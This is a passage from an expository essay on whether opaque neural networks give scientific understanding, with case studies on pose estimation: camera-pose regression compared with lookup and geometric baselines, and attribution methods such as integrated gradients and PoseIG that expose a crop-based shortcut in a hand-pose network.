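Beisbart returned to the question in 2025 and tried to say exactly what is missing. He starts from what he calls the simple setting, where a scientist has trained a network, which takes skill but no theory of the subject, and runs it once. She learns from the output that something is the case, and Beisbart asks whether she now also understands why.

To find out, Beisbart rewrites the network's calculation as an argument. For the thrower it would go like this:

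- The photograph has these pixel values.
- In such photographs, the depth of the wrist depends on the pixel values in the way that a function $f$ specifies, and $f$ is the function that the network computes.
- Therefore, the wrist is 24 cm in front of the elbow.

Even if the argument is sound, its second premise is only that the network gets the right answer, which isn't a law, a cause or a mechanism. Breaking down $f$ might yield premises that do state one, such as that a forearm has a fixed length or that a nearer object hides a farther one, or it might yield thousands of correlations between sleeves, backgrounds and arm positions. As long as the scientist doesn't know which, she has no explanation to accept, let alone reason with.

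An ordinary weather simulation may be too complicated for anyone to follow from start to finish, but its programmers built in the Navier-Stokes equations, which are physical laws of how fluids move. People therefore know that its calculation has laws among its premises. Neural networks have outperformed traditional weather models, yet engineers can train them with almost no meteorology. So Beisbart thinks that complexity alone isn't the problem. People lack a description of what the network does in terms of air pressure and temperature or, for a pose network, in terms of limbs and light.

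Pose estimation has a further difficulty that forecasting doesn't, because it infers a cause from its effect. Today's weather helps to cause tomorrow's, so a calculation that runs from one to the other could in principle follow the causes. In a photograph, the pixel values are an effect of the pose. The thrower's wrist is in front of her elbow because she is throwing a ball. Even if $f$ contained every relevant law of optics, the calculation would not explain why her arm is in that position, just as a barometer reading doesn't explain a storm. At best it could explain how the position can be inferred from the photograph. A pose network is therefore a candidate for explaining the vision problem, but a very poor one for explaining the movement of bodies. Beisbart limits his argument to prediction and does not discuss this kind of inference.

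Researchers sometimes know that a network contains an explanation. Beisbart gives the example of a network that Lemos and colleagues trained on the orbits of the planets and used to recover Newton's law of gravitation. They had built the network so that parts of it represented forces between pairs of bodies, and had assumed Newton's second and third laws. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out". The same would hold for a pose network whose designers wrote in the projection equations and fixed the length of each bone. They could truthfully say that the network uses foreshortening, but they would have known about foreshortening before they built it.

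Someone could object that a scientist with a working network can answer any what-if question by running it again. She can lengthen the thrower's forearm in the picture and see how the estimated depth changes, and answering such questions is a large part of what philosophers mean by understanding. Beisbart replies that the understanding then belongs to the scientist and the computer together, while he is asking what people understand on their own. Whether to exclude the computer seems partly a matter of choice, since an engineer who needs a calculator can still understand bridges. But unlike the scientist with the network, the engineer knows what she is asking the calculator to work out. Beisbart makes a stronger point when he says that the network may contain no explanation, in which case neither the scientist nor the computer has one.

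She could also run the network so often that she develops a feel for it and can predict its output. Beisbart accepts this as understanding, but of another kind. Someone has what philosophers call objectual understanding when they grasp how the parts of a subject are connected, even if the connections are only statistical. An engineer at a fitness app who can tell at a glance which squats the program will get wrong has a good deal of this understanding, but she may have no idea why a photograph of a squat determines the angle of the knee.

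Comparing runs of a model can also support a causal conclusion that a single run can't. Knüsel and Baumberger used a machine-learning model, though not a neural network, that related the Earth's temperature to the factors that heat and cool it. They ran it once with the human contribution and once without, and only the first run reproduced the observed warming. If the model is accurate, this supports the conclusion that human activity is a partial cause. Beisbart accepts the method, provided that the model gets the relevant correlations right and that changing one input doesn't also change other causes.

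The second condition is easy to break with photographs. Suppose a researcher paints out a thrower's ball, and the network's estimate of the thrower's wrist position moves by 10 cm. The network may have been using the ball to infer posture. But the paint also removed the edges where the ball met the fingers, and left a kind of smooth patch that may never occur in the training pictures. To tell which of these changes moved the estimate, the researcher would need to test several other versions of the photograph, such as one with a ball of another colour, one with the ball further from the hand, or one with an equally large patch elsewhere.

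Beisbart notes that this method doesn't require detailed knowledge of the network's inner workings. This is a considerable concession to Sullivan, since it means researchers can find a relevant factor with a largely opaque model. He insists only that finding a factor is not yet a full explanation. On his account, the verdict on the thrower's network would change if researchers could state which facts about limbs and light its calculation uses, show that the output depends on them, and work out new cases from those facts themselves.

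### Not knowing how, and not knowing what

The philosopher Florian Boge distinguishes two kinds of opacity, a distinction central to Justin's argument. H-opacity means that people do not know how a network gets from input to output. W-opacity means that they do not know what it has learned, that is, which properties of the data guide the result. Large climate simulations are also h-opaque, but w-opacity is peculiar to deep networks, because the programmers of a simulation choose the relevant properties themselves.

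Researchers can find out something about what a network has learned without knowing the steps of its calculation. Particle physicists have done this with networks that sort simulated collisions into interesting and uninteresting ones. To learn which quantities a network depended on, they adjusted the data so that one quantity, such as a particle's mass, no longer carried any information, and recorded how much worse the network did. Researchers could test a pose network in the same way, without examining its weights, by evening out the shading in every picture and measuring how much less accurate the depth estimates become.

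The physicists had an advantage, though, because the collisions came from their own simulations and they already had a list of quantities that might matter. Vision scientists have a list too, including foreshortening, occlusion, shading and common postures. If a network depended on a clue not on that list, this kind of test could show that the known clues don't account for its accuracy, but it couldn't identify the missing one.

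Justin concludes that there is reason for pessimism. He argues that not knowing how a network computes only prevents people from understanding the network, whereas not knowing what it has learned prevents them from using it to understand the world. Deep Patient, for example, might have found an important new sign of schizophrenia without anyone knowing. Justin also extends Chirimuuta's argument about models of the brain to other sciences. The argument is that when simple models predicted well, accuracy and understanding improved together, but deep networks have improved accuracy without adding much understanding.

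The history of pose estimation fits this description rather well. Taylor's pre-network program is a few lines of geometry that anybody can learn, but it needed a person to decide which end of each limb was nearer. Networks now determine this without help, and the people who train them can't say what the networks base it on. Justin would therefore probably say that the thrower's network has extended what computers can do but added very little to what people understand about vision.

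But this argument is about the present state of knowledge, and Justin accepts that saliency maps and similar methods can extract some information. Experiments can reduce our ignorance of what a network has learned, as the Cue3D study did, for example, by disturbing the edges in pictures. Justin's verdict should change gradually as such results accumulate, and most of all if one of them revealed a depth cue that vision scientists had missed.

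Beisbart reports a more radical objection from Boge, that the variables and parameters inside a network have no content concerning the network's subject. The symbol $L$ in the foreshortening equation stands for the length of a forearm because someone decided that it should, whereas nobody decided what the activations in layer 12 of a pose network should stand for. Beisbart agrees that it is easiest to describe a network's variables and parameters simply as parts of the network, but thinks they may still carry explanatory information.

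Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out how trained networks produce their outputs, generally assume that the activations represent something. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) examine this assumption in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. They point out that the field uses "feature" both for something inside the network, such as a neuron or a pattern across many neurons, and for the property of the input that it represents. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. In a pose network, the vehicle might be a pattern of activations across fifty neurons, and the content might be the apparent length of the forearm.

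Separating the two makes part of Boge's objection testable. Researchers would have to change a pattern in the network that varies with the length of the forearm, and see the estimated depth change as the foreshortening equation predicts. The correlation with forearm length would not be enough, because many things in a network vary together by accident. For Williams and colleagues, a representation must have the function of carrying information that the system uses to behave appropriately. Beisbart similarly says that a network must use an explanatory variable to make its predictions, not just contain it. If the experiment worked in many photographs, it would be hard to maintain that the pattern had nothing to do with forearms. It wouldn't settle exactly what gives a representation its content, which philosophers still dispute.

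Williams and colleagues also warn against expecting one true list of a network's parts. Biologists study the same animal as a set of organs, cells or molecules, and no level is the only real one. One researcher may describe a pose network by its attention heads and another by thousands of small features, and both can be right if their descriptions let them predict what happens when they change something. This makes Beisbart's demand easier to meet than it may appear, because a researcher can show that a network estimates the depth of a forearm from its length without a complete account of its five billion weights. Since several descriptions can be right, she also has to say what hers is for. A description that lets her steer the output may not help her predict which photographs the network will get wrong.

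### Ideas from a black box

Opacity matters least when a network only supplies an idea. Beisbart considers this use uncontroversial and cites Eamon Duede, who has defended it at length. Duede relies on an old distinction between the context of discovery, in which scientists come up with hypotheses, and the context of justification, in which they show that the hypotheses are true. Scientists can justify a hypothesis regardless of how they came up with it, even if an opaque network suggested it.

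One of Duede's cases is from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians suspected that certain geometric measurements of a knot were connected with an algebraic number, its signature, but didn't know how. They trained a network to predict the signature from the measurements. It was right about 78 per cent of the time, well above chance, which suggested that a connection existed. They then checked which measurements affected the predictions most, and three stood out. The mathematicians used these three to form a conjecture, found counterexamples, corrected it and proved the corrected version. The proof doesn't use the network, so the theorem holds even though nobody knows how the network worked.

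A vision scientist could use a pose network in the same way. She might find that it estimates limb depth correctly in pictures where the joint positions alone don't determine it, but does worse when someone edits out the shadows on the ground. She might then work out from optics how a hand's shadow limits where the hand can be, and test her result on new pictures. The derivation would explain how such pictures reveal depth, and it would be just as good if she had thought of it without the network. Duede would presumably say that the network contributed to the discovery but not to the explanation.

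He would judge differently if the network's output were itself the finding. If a clinic used a pose network to report that patients with a certain disease swing their left arm less than healthy people, the estimates would have to be right, and readers may ask why they should trust them. The clinic could check the estimates without knowing how the network works, by recording some of the patients with a marker-based tracking system at the same time and comparing the results. That would justify the measurements for similar patients and cameras, but not for patients in long coats, for whom some knowledge of what the network relies on would help.

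The defence also works only when researchers want to explain something other than the network. The mathematicians wanted to understand knots, so they could then set the network aside. Anyone who wants to know how this particular network found the thrower's wrist can't do that, because a proof that shadows determine depth, for example, doesn't show that the network uses shadows.

### Disagreements about words and about networks

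Some of the dispute disappears once people say what they mean by understanding. Sullivan leaves open exactly what understanding is, and counts a possible explanation as a step towards it. For Beisbart, explanatory understanding requires a correct explanation that the person can use. Sullivan could therefore say that a researcher with one correct estimate of the thrower's wrist understands a little, while Beisbart could say that the researcher lacks explanatory understanding. They might still agree completely about what the researcher knows and can do.

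Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, whose view Justin summarises, use these terms in yet another way. For them, complexity can make an explanation hard to understand but can't stop it from being an explanation. A derivation with a billion steps still derives its conclusion. In that sense, the full list of a pose network's multiplications may already explain its output, even though people can't take it in. This could be right about the network's behaviour, but it doesn't carry over to the vision problem, because a list of multiplications contains no statement about arms or light.

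Sullivan also disagrees with Räz and Beisbart about how closely researchers must examine a network before they can learn from it, and no definition will settle this. Sullivan thinks that knowing how the network was trained, together with saliency maps, is enough to make understanding possible. According to Justin, Räz and Beisbart reply that a saliency map can look right even when something is wrong with the model.

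Two imaginary pose networks both place the thrower's wrist correctly, and a saliency map highlights the forearm for each. One network infers depth from the forearm's apparent length, and the other from the way her sleeve darkens towards the cuff. Background science supports both methods equally, since geometry connects length with depth and optics connects shading with slope. The researcher therefore cannot tell from the saliency maps or the background science which method each network uses.

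How much this weakens Sullivan's position depends on what her link includes. If it includes evidence about which clue a network uses, then researchers can reduce link uncertainty only by learning more about the network, and she and her critics largely agree. If it doesn't, a researcher can still believe the wrong explanation, however strong the link is. Beisbart finds her definition unclear on roughly this point. Sullivan's examples suggest that the link does include such evidence, because she blames Deep Patient's weak link partly on its use of doctors' decisions, which is a fact about what the network had learned.

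Both networks use sound methods, so someone who only wants to know how photographs can reveal depth may not care which one she has. The difference matters a great deal if she must decide whether to use it in a physiotherapy clinic, where patients have bare arms and the light is flat. Those conditions remove the shading that one network relies on, but not the length cue that the other uses. A few dozen photographs taken in the clinic, with the true depths measured separately, would probably be enough to show which network she has.

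## Testing whether a network solves the problem or looks up similar images

Marr pointed out that different algorithms fail in different ways, so researchers can test a network from the outside by choosing photographs on which two possible methods would give different answers. A network could achieve high accuracy by finding the training pictures most like the new one and copying or blending their labels. It would then score well on test pictures that resembled the training pictures and badly on others.

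Camera pose is a good case for this test because people already know a correct method. *Understanding the Limitations of CNN-based Absolute Camera Pose Regression* (Sattler, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) studied networks that estimate from one photograph where a camera stood and which way it pointed. Engineers train a separate network for each place, using pictures of that place with known camera poses. Engineers report two errors, which *A Critical Analysis of Image-based Camera Pose Estimation Techniques* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defines as the distance between the estimated and true positions, and the smallest rotation that would align the estimated orientation with the true one.

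The established alternative uses geometry. A program builds a three-dimensional map of the place from the training pictures and matches points in the new photograph to points on the map. It then searches for the camera pose from which the map points would appear where the photograph shows them. Sattler and colleagues used one such program, Active Search, for comparison.

### Deriving a failure from the last layer

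Sattler and colleagues divide a pose-regression network into three stages. Convolutional layers extract features from the image $I$. Further layers turn the features into a list of numbers, $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_n$. The last layer multiplies these by fixed weights and adds up the results, so the estimated position is

$$\hat{c} = c_b + \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_j(I)\, c_j .$$

Here $c_b$ and every $c_j$ are sets of three coordinates that stay the same for all photographs. The predicted position is in effect reached by starting at $c_b$ and taking $n$ steps in fixed directions, and the photograph determines only how long each step is. The predicted orientation has the same form. Sattler and colleagues call each $c_j$, together with its counterpart for orientation, a base pose.

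This description follows from the arithmetic of the last layer, so it holds whatever the network has learned. It also doesn't limit the network much, because steps in enough different directions can reach any position. Sattler and colleagues accept that a suitable network with enough data should be able to learn accurate poses from new viewpoints. The difficulty arises when the training pictures don't require the network to learn this.

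Suppose someone photographs a shop while walking past it in a straight line, 5 m from the shop front. Let $x$ be the distance along the path and $y$ the distance behind it, so that every training picture has $y = 0$ and an $x$ between 0 and 10 m. A network with only two base translations can fit all of them:

$$c_b = (5, 0), \qquad c_1 = (1, 0), \qquad c_2 = (-1, 0).$$

For the picture at $x = 8$, the weights 3 and 0 give $(8, 0)$. For the picture at $x = 3$, the weights 0 and 2 give $(3, 0)$. The training loss can be zero. Now the photographer steps back 2 m from the path at $x = 8$ and takes a test picture from $(8, 2)$. The network's estimate is

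$$\hat{c} = (5 + \alpha_1 - \alpha_2,\; 0),$$

which has $y = 0$ for any weights at all. The error is at least 2 m.

Geometry still works from the new position. An object of width $w$ at distance $Z$ spans $fw/Z$ pixels, where $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels. If $f$ is 700, a window 1 m wide spans 140 pixels from the path and 100 pixels from 2 m further back. A program given the window's width can calculate the new distance as $700 \times 1/100 = 7$ m, even if nobody has photographed the shop from there.

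The derivation shows that a network can fit its training pictures perfectly and still be unable to predict a camera position off the line. Other solutions also fit the pictures, so Sattler and colleagues needed experiments to find out which kind of solution training produces.

### An escalator and a row of buildings

For one experiment, they took training pictures while riding up an escalator and test pictures while riding down in another lane, still facing upwards. For another, they took training pictures while walking parallel to building facades and test pictures from further away. They trained two well-known networks, PoseNet and MapNet, on each scene.

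Both networks placed the test cameras on or near the training line, while Active Search handled both scenes well. MapNet failed as the derivation describes. Most of its base translations lay along a line, and it used the others mainly to deal with camera shake. PoseNet's base translations were scattered much more widely, so it could have placed cameras off the line, but it never did. Its errors came from the earlier layers, which produced unsuitable weights for the new views. The theory therefore predicted PoseNet's errors correctly but for the wrong reason, and Sattler and colleagues could tell only because they also inspected its last layer.

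On more varied routes, the networks did well in some places, such as where the test route crossed the training route. Elsewhere they tended to place the camera near a part of the training route that looked similar. When the training pictures were taken along several parallel lines, the networks placed test cameras close to those lines and did not interpolate properly between them.

Denser training pictures made MapNet more accurate, but it remained less accurate than Active Search. Sattler and colleagues built a computer model of Shop Facade, a scene in the Cambridge Landmarks collection, and rendered extra pictures from a regular grid of positions. Increasing the training set from 203 pictures to 9,412 reduced MapNet's median errors from 1.07 m and 4.70° to 0.33 m and 1.46°. Active Search had median errors of 0.01 m and 0.04° with the original 203.

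### Comparing the networks with a plain lookup

If a network mostly looks up similar pictures, it should not be much more accurate than a program that does nothing else. Sattler and colleagues took such a program, DenseVLAD, from earlier work. It summarises each photograph as 4,096 numbers, using hand-designed image features. Given a new photograph, it finds the training photograph with the closest summary and returns that photograph's pose. A variant finds the blend of about 20 training summaries that best matches the new one, and blends their poses in the same proportions. Neither version uses camera geometry or needs training on the place in question.

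No network that worked from a single image consistently beat this baseline. MapNet was more accurate than the blended lookup on King's College, another Cambridge scene, but on Shop Facade its position error was 1.49 m and the lookup's was 0.90 m. On Street, the largest scene, one version of PoseNet was off by 20.3 m, DenseVLAD by 5.2 m and Active Search by 0.85 m. DenseVLAD also beat the networks in an indoor collection with large blank walls, where one would expect learned features to have an advantage. On pictures taken from a car, two versions of MapNet were more accurate than image lookup on a 1.1 km loop but much less accurate on a 9.6 km route.

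The networks often did better than lookup, so they can't have been simply copying poses from the training set. Sattler and colleagues also point out that one can write any estimate as the estimate for a similar training picture plus an offset, but this holds for any two pictures and any network with a linear last layer, even one that had learned geometry perfectly. The pattern of errors is better evidence that the networks resemble lookup.

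Tatarchenko, Richter and colleagues ran the same kind of test on networks that build a three-dimensional model of an object from one picture (*What Do Single-view 3D Reconstruction Networks Learn?*, 2019). A retrieval program had a higher average score than all three networks they tested, and was best for 30 of 55 kinds of object. For most kinds, a statistical test could not distinguish the program's distribution of scores from a network's. They concluded that the networks recognise objects and do not reconstruct them. That goes somewhat beyond the evidence, since two methods can make equally large errors on different pictures. They also identified a plausible reason why networks would rely on recognition. In the usual training data, all objects of one kind face the same way, which makes recognition an easy shortcut, meaning a way to get right answers on those data without solving the problem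 itself.

### Blaming the training pictures

In *Reassessing the Limitations of CNN Methods for Camera Pose Regression* (2021), Ng, Lopez-Rodriguez and colleagues agreed that pose networks extrapolate badly, but thought the training pictures were the cause. In the Street scene, the training cameras face mainly in four directions, 90° apart. To check whether the scene was too large for the network, the researchers trained it on the test pictures themselves, and it had a position error of 0.89 m and a rotation error of 1.50°. This result doesn't measure how well the network would do on new pictures, but it shows that the network had enough capacity for the scene.

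The researchers then made artificial training pictures with a program that estimated the depth of each pixel in a real photograph and calculated where that pixel would appear to a camera in a different pose. A network trained with these pictures had errors of 0.24 m and 0.38° on King's College, better than Active Search. On Street, its best position error was 3.85 m, lower than that of every lookup program but more than four times that of Active Search. The variety of poses mattered more than the number of pictures. In one indoor scene, training on 400 real photographs and one artificial view for each gave better results than training on all 4,000 real photographs.

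These results refute the idea that a regression network can't learn the task. They are less of an answer to Sattler and colleagues, who had allowed that a network might succeed with enough suitable data. The new system also begins by looking up the most similar training picture, and the network estimates only the difference between the two camera poses. Its designers used the known geometry of projection to make the artificial pictures. The network may have learned that geometry from the pictures, or it may just have had more examples to interpolate between.

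### Pose regression in 2025 and 2026

Recent single-image systems also train on artificial views. In *Adversarial Exploitation of Data Diversity Improves Visual Localization*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2024) trained a network called RAP on rendered pictures with new camera poses and lighting. They tested it on a scene from the 2019 study in which parts of the test route lie well away from the real training pictures. RAP placed the cameras there fairly accurately, and they argue that its performance "cannot be explained merely by memorization". But they had generated artificial views up to about 3.5 m from the real ones, which may have filled much of the gap.

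A stricter test removed every training picture, real or artificial, that was too close to a test camera. Widening this exclusion zone to 80 cm and 2.5° raised RAP's median errors on Shop Facade from 33 cm and 1.26° to 49 cm and 2.20°. A program that copied the nearest remaining pose would always be off by at least 80 cm or at least 2.5°, so RAP probably does more than copy, though it could still be interpolating between views on either side of the zone.

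Some designs leave the network less of the geometry to learn. The network in *GRLoc* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) predicts a viewing direction and a point in space for each of 256 image patches, and a fixed formula then computes the camera pose. On Shop Facade, its errors were 15 cm and 0.48°, compared with 39 cm and 1.67° for the same architecture trained to output the pose directly.

Supplying geometry is not always enough, though. In *Map-Relative Pose Regression for Visual Re-Localization*, Chen, Cavallari and colleagues (2024) combined a network that predicts the three-dimensional coordinates of what each part of a picture shows with a second network that converts those coordinates into a camera pose. They trained the second network on 450 places, randomly shifting and rotating the coordinates so that it could not memorise a pose for each picture. The system located 47.2 per cent of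 test pictures to within 10 cm and 5°. When they trained both networks from scratch on each test place, the figure was 0.7 per cent, which they attributed to a failure to learn geometry. In a third version, the second network received coordinates from a ready-trained first network but learned only from the test place. This version reached just 2.9 per cent, so the second network evidently also needed examples from many places.

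The table gives median errors for two Cambridge scenes. GLACE, the last entry, uses a network to predict three-dimensional coordinates and a geometric solver to compute the pose.

| Method | How it finds the pose | King's College | Shop Facade |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoseNet | Regression from one image | 1.92 m, 5.40° | 1.46 m, 8.08° |
| MapNet | Regression from one image | 1.07 m, 1.89° | 1.49 m, 4.22° |
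| DenseVLAD, blended | Lookup | 1.48 m, 4.45° | 0.90 m, 4.32° |
| Ng and colleagues | Lookup, then regression | 0.24 m, 0.38° | 0.26 m, 1.06° |
| RAP | Regression from one image | 0.52 m, 0.90° | 0.33 m, 1.48° |
| GRLoc | Predicted geometry, then a formula | 0.34 m, 0.42° | 0.15 m, 0.48° |
| Active Search | Matching and geometry | 0.42 m, 0.55° | 0.12 m, 0.40° |
| GLACE | Predicted coordinates, then geometry | 0.19 m, 0.3° | 0.04 m, 0.2° |

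The best single-image networks are now much more accurate than the 2019 lookup baseline and about as accurate as Active Search, but less accurate than newer geometric methods. The survey *Video Understanding* (2026) still warns that such networks may behave much like retrieval unless their training covers viewpoints densely or they have strong prior information about the scene.

Many researchers have moved on to networks that need no training on the place and instead compare a new photograph with reference pictures whose camera poses are known. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Learned 3D Models Add to Localization from Posed References?*, tested eight such models and variants against geometric estimation from the same references. The result depended heavily on the baseline, and a comparison using only an older program for matching points would have greatly overestimated what one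 network, VGGT, added. With two references and the older program, VGGT located more pictures correctly than geometry did on four of five test sets, by up to 33 percentage points. With a newer matching program it was ahead on only one, and with four references it was behind on all five.

### Inferring a method from its errors

The failures on the escalator are strong evidence that PoseNet and MapNet had not learned geometry they could apply to new viewpoints. This argument depends on the fact that Active Search located the cameras from the same pictures, which shows that the pictures contained enough information.

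The failures don't show what the networks had learned instead. They might have relied on a particular doorway, the slant of a roof or the colour of a wall, and any of these could have led them to place the test cameras on the training line.

A network's success, or even a failure that geometry would predict, is harder to interpret. *Reloc3r* (2024) describes a network that estimates the difference in pose between two pictures. When one picture is zoomed in three or four times further than the other, the network still estimates rotation well but gets position clearly wrong. Zooming in and moving closer have similar effects on a picture, so a geometric method that didn't know the zoom would have the same trouble. A network that judged distance from the familiar sizes of doors and people would have it too.

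For human pose, Chen and Ramanan's library search can serve as the lookup baseline. If a network barely improves on it, there is little reason to think the network does more than retrieve common postures. A stronger test would predict a specific error. Suppose everyone in the training pictures is an adult with a forearm of about 26 cm, and the test picture shows a child whose 18 cm forearm is parallel to the image. If the network has learned the foreshortening equation with a fixed adult length, and gets the scale right, it should place the child's wrist $\sqrt{26^2 - 18^2} \approx 19$ cm nearer or further than the elbow, when both are actually at the same depth. Errors that followed this formula across children of different sizes would be good evidence that the network uses apparent length in this way, though they wouldn't show which activations encode the length or how later layers turn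 it into depth.

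## Finding which parts of the image an estimate depends on

The test with the child's forearm works only for someone who already suspects that the network uses apparent length. Attribution methods don't require a hypothesis about what the network uses. Researchers apply them to one photograph and one estimate, and get a number for each pixel that measures how much it contributed to the estimate. These numbers can be drawn as an image, called a saliency map or attribution map.

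### Integrated gradients

The simplest such number is the gradient, which is how fast the output changes as a pixel gets slightly brighter. It fails when the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network with one input, $x$, whose output equals $x$ up to 1 and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although the output is 1 rather than 0 only because of the input.

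Their solution starts from a baseline $x'$, an image that stands for the absence of information, such as a black rectangle. A program fades from the baseline to the photograph and adds up the gradients on the way. Let $F$ be the score to explain and $\alpha$ the position along the fade, from 0 to 1. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{dF}{d\alpha} = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}.$$

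Integrating from 0 to 1 gives $F(x) - F(x')$ on the left and one term per pixel on the right. That term is the pixel's integrated gradient:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

The contributions therefore add up to the whole change in the score, a property called completeness. In the one-input example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the fade and 0 for the second. The integral is 1/2, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the input a contribution of 1, which equals the output.

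### Adapting the method to joints

With a black baseline, the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is zero for every black pixel, so a black shirt gets no credit however much the network depends on it. He et al. confirmed this bias on pictures in which they painted the person black or white. Their method, PoseIG, starts instead from a heavily blurred copy of the photograph and gradually sharpens it. Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan had already proposed a blurred path for image classifiers in *Attribution in Scale and Space* (2020). They argued that Gaussian blur removes detail without adding new structure, whereas a random-noise baseline can add some.

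Blurring doesn't change all pixels at the same pace. As the image sharpens, broad patches of colour appear before fine edges. The formula in *Attribution in Scale and Space* therefore multiplies each gradient by the pixel's rate of change at that moment, inside the integral. PoseIG's published formula keeps the fixed factor $x_i - x'_i$ outside the integral, which is correct only for a straight fade. Its maps may still show fairly well how credit is distributed across the image, but the formula no longer guarantees completeness.

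Integrated gradients also need a single score, and a pose network outputs coordinates. For a classifier the score is the probability of a class. He and colleagues replaced it with

$$S = \exp\left(-c\,\lVert \hat{J} - J \rVert^2\right),$$

where $\hat{J}$ is the estimated position of the joint, $J$ the true one, and $c$ is 0.3. The score is 1 for a perfect estimate, 0.74 at a distance of one unit and 0.07 at three. They first convert every network's output to coordinates, so that they can compare networks that produce heatmaps with networks that don't.

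Because the score contains the true position, a PoseIG map shows what brought the estimate close to the truth, which isn't always what produced the estimate. The chain rule makes the difference clear:

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i} = -2c\,S\,(\hat{J} - J)\cdot\frac{\partial \hat{J}}{\partial x_i}.$$

A pixel gets no credit for moving the estimate at right angles to the error. At a distance of ten units, $S$ is about $10^{-13}$, so its gradient is also close to zero. The map for a badly misplaced wrist therefore comes almost entirely from the blurred versions of the image that gave a better estimate.

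He and colleagues summarise each map with three indices. The foreground index is the average credit of the pixels on the person, divided by the average over the whole image. If the person fills a quarter of the crop and gets half the credit, the index is 2. The locality index is the same ratio for a small area around the joint's true position. The diffusion index, from *Interpreting Super-Resolution Networks with Local Attribution Maps* (2020), measures how widely the credit is spread. It is a rescaled Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, and runs from near 0, when a few pixels have all the credit, to 100, when every pixel has the same amount.

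### What body-pose networks draw on

He and colleagues compared six body-pose networks on COCO photographs. Credit was concentrated near the joint for wrists, ankles and the face. It was spread over more of the picture for hips and shoulders, and HRNet's estimate of one right hip depended on the head and legs. The paper's supplement says the opposite about spread, but agrees that credit is more local towards the ends of the limbs. That local pattern is plausible because an ankle usually has a visible outline, while clothing covers a hip.

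The networks trained to match target heatmaps had clearly higher locality than the two trained on coordinates, Integral Regression and RLE. Since the heatmap group included both convolutional networks and the transformer TransPose, He and colleagues concluded that the loss, rather than the architecture, was probably the main cause of the difference.

When people were small, partly hidden or only partly in the picture, all six networks drew on a wider area and used less of the person. The change was largest for the heatmap networks. The diffusion index rose by 4.03 for a heatmap network with a ResNet-50 backbone and by 2.17 for RLE, while their foreground indices fell by 0.52 and 0.41. In He and colleagues' examples of hidden joints, the two coordinate-trained networks also had smaller errors. But drawing on more of the body doesn't guarantee a better estimate. TransPose used a wider area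 than the other heatmap networks, but its average error on hard cases was 9.47 pixels, compared with 8.59 for HRNet, and in one picture it confused a hidden left knee with the right one.

These figures come from the 300 photographs in each collection on which the networks' performance differed most, so they may not hold for ordinary pictures. He and colleagues also found that body joints with errors above 10 pixels mostly had low locality. A network may make such errors when it makes little use of the area around the joint, but the pattern could also be partly a by-product of the score, which is close to zero for errors this large.

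### The knuckle shortcut

The most striking result came from a network that He and colleagues trained to output the coordinates of 21 hand joints directly. The knuckles at the base of the fingers had the lowest error, but also the lowest foreground index and the highest diffusion index. The network was therefore using the background to help locate them.

The average foreground index differed little between knuckles (1.75) and other joints (1.81), but the difference was much clearer in individual cases. He and colleagues counted the estimates that were in the lowest quarter for both error and foreground index. If error and foreground use were unrelated, about 6 per cent of all estimates would fall in both quarters. The actual figures were 7.44 per cent for knuckles, 2.7 per cent for other joints and 16.25 per cent for the knuckle of the middle finger. In one of these cases, the map showed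 the credit concentrated on the background, away from the knuckle.

He and colleagues suspected the way engineers prepare the training images. Most programs crop the photograph to the hand, then shift, rotate or rescale the crop to vary the training data. Shifting a finished crop 15 pixels to the right leaves a black strip 15 pixels wide along its left edge. Because the knuckles usually lie near the centre of the original crop, a network could learn to estimate their new position from the width of the strip, without using any pixels of the hand. It would place them 15 pixels to the right of the centre in this example, and at the centre when there is no strip.

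To test the idea, they made a second set of test pictures by moving and rescaling the boxes around the hands. They also trained the network in two other ways. One was to shift and rotate the whole photograph before cropping it, which leaves no black strips. The other was to shift the centre of the crop randomly by up to 20 pixels, so that the knuckles were no longer always in the same place in the crop. The table gives the average errors, and its last column gives the share of middle-knuckle estimates with both low error and little use of the foreground.

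| Training | Knuckles: usual crops | Knuckles: shifted crops | Other joints: usual crops | Other joints: shifted crops | Middle knuckle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.46 | 43.89 | 15.23 | 41.04 | 16.25% |
| Shift first, then crop | 12.56 | 12.87 | 16.49 | 17.27 | 10.00% |
| Crop noise | 12.3 | 11.68 | 14.93 | 15.14 | 6.56% |

On shifted crops, the standard network's knuckle error rose from 12.46 to 43.89. Removing the black strips during training prevented this rise, and so did varying the crop centres. He and colleagues therefore concluded that the shortcut came from the strips and steady crop centres together.

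But the error for other joints rose almost as much, from 15.23 to 41.04, and a rule about the centre of the crop doesn't locate a fingertip. The table shows that the standard network depended on fixed crops in general. It may have learned where each joint of a typical hand falls in a typical crop, with the knuckles as the easiest case. The results don't isolate the effect of the black strips either. One could test this directly by painting a strip along the edge of an ordinary crop, without changing the hand, and measuring how far the knuckle estimate moved.

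The foreground index is not a reliable sign of a sound method. It rose on shifted crops for all three networks, including the standard one, whose estimates had become useless.

### Giving credit to joints

Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *XPose*, measured which parts of the body an estimate depends on, which a map of pixels does not show. They covered one keypoint at a time with a patch of random noise and recorded how much average precision fell for each keypoint. Average precision for the left wrist was 73.2 with nothing covered. It fell by 27.3 points when they covered the wrist itself, by 9.4 when they covered the left elbow and by 2.9 when they covered the left shoulder. Covering a hip lowered average precision for that hip by only about 4 points. For the left eye, covering the nose lowered average precision more than covering the eye did, probably because the two are so close together.

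Covering one joint at a time can miss joints that substitute for each other. Qiu and colleagues therefore also calculated Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. Here the players are keypoints, and the proceeds $v(S)$ are the accuracy for one joint when only the keypoints in the set $S$ are visible. The program uncovers the keypoints one by one and credits each with the improvement it brings. The Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

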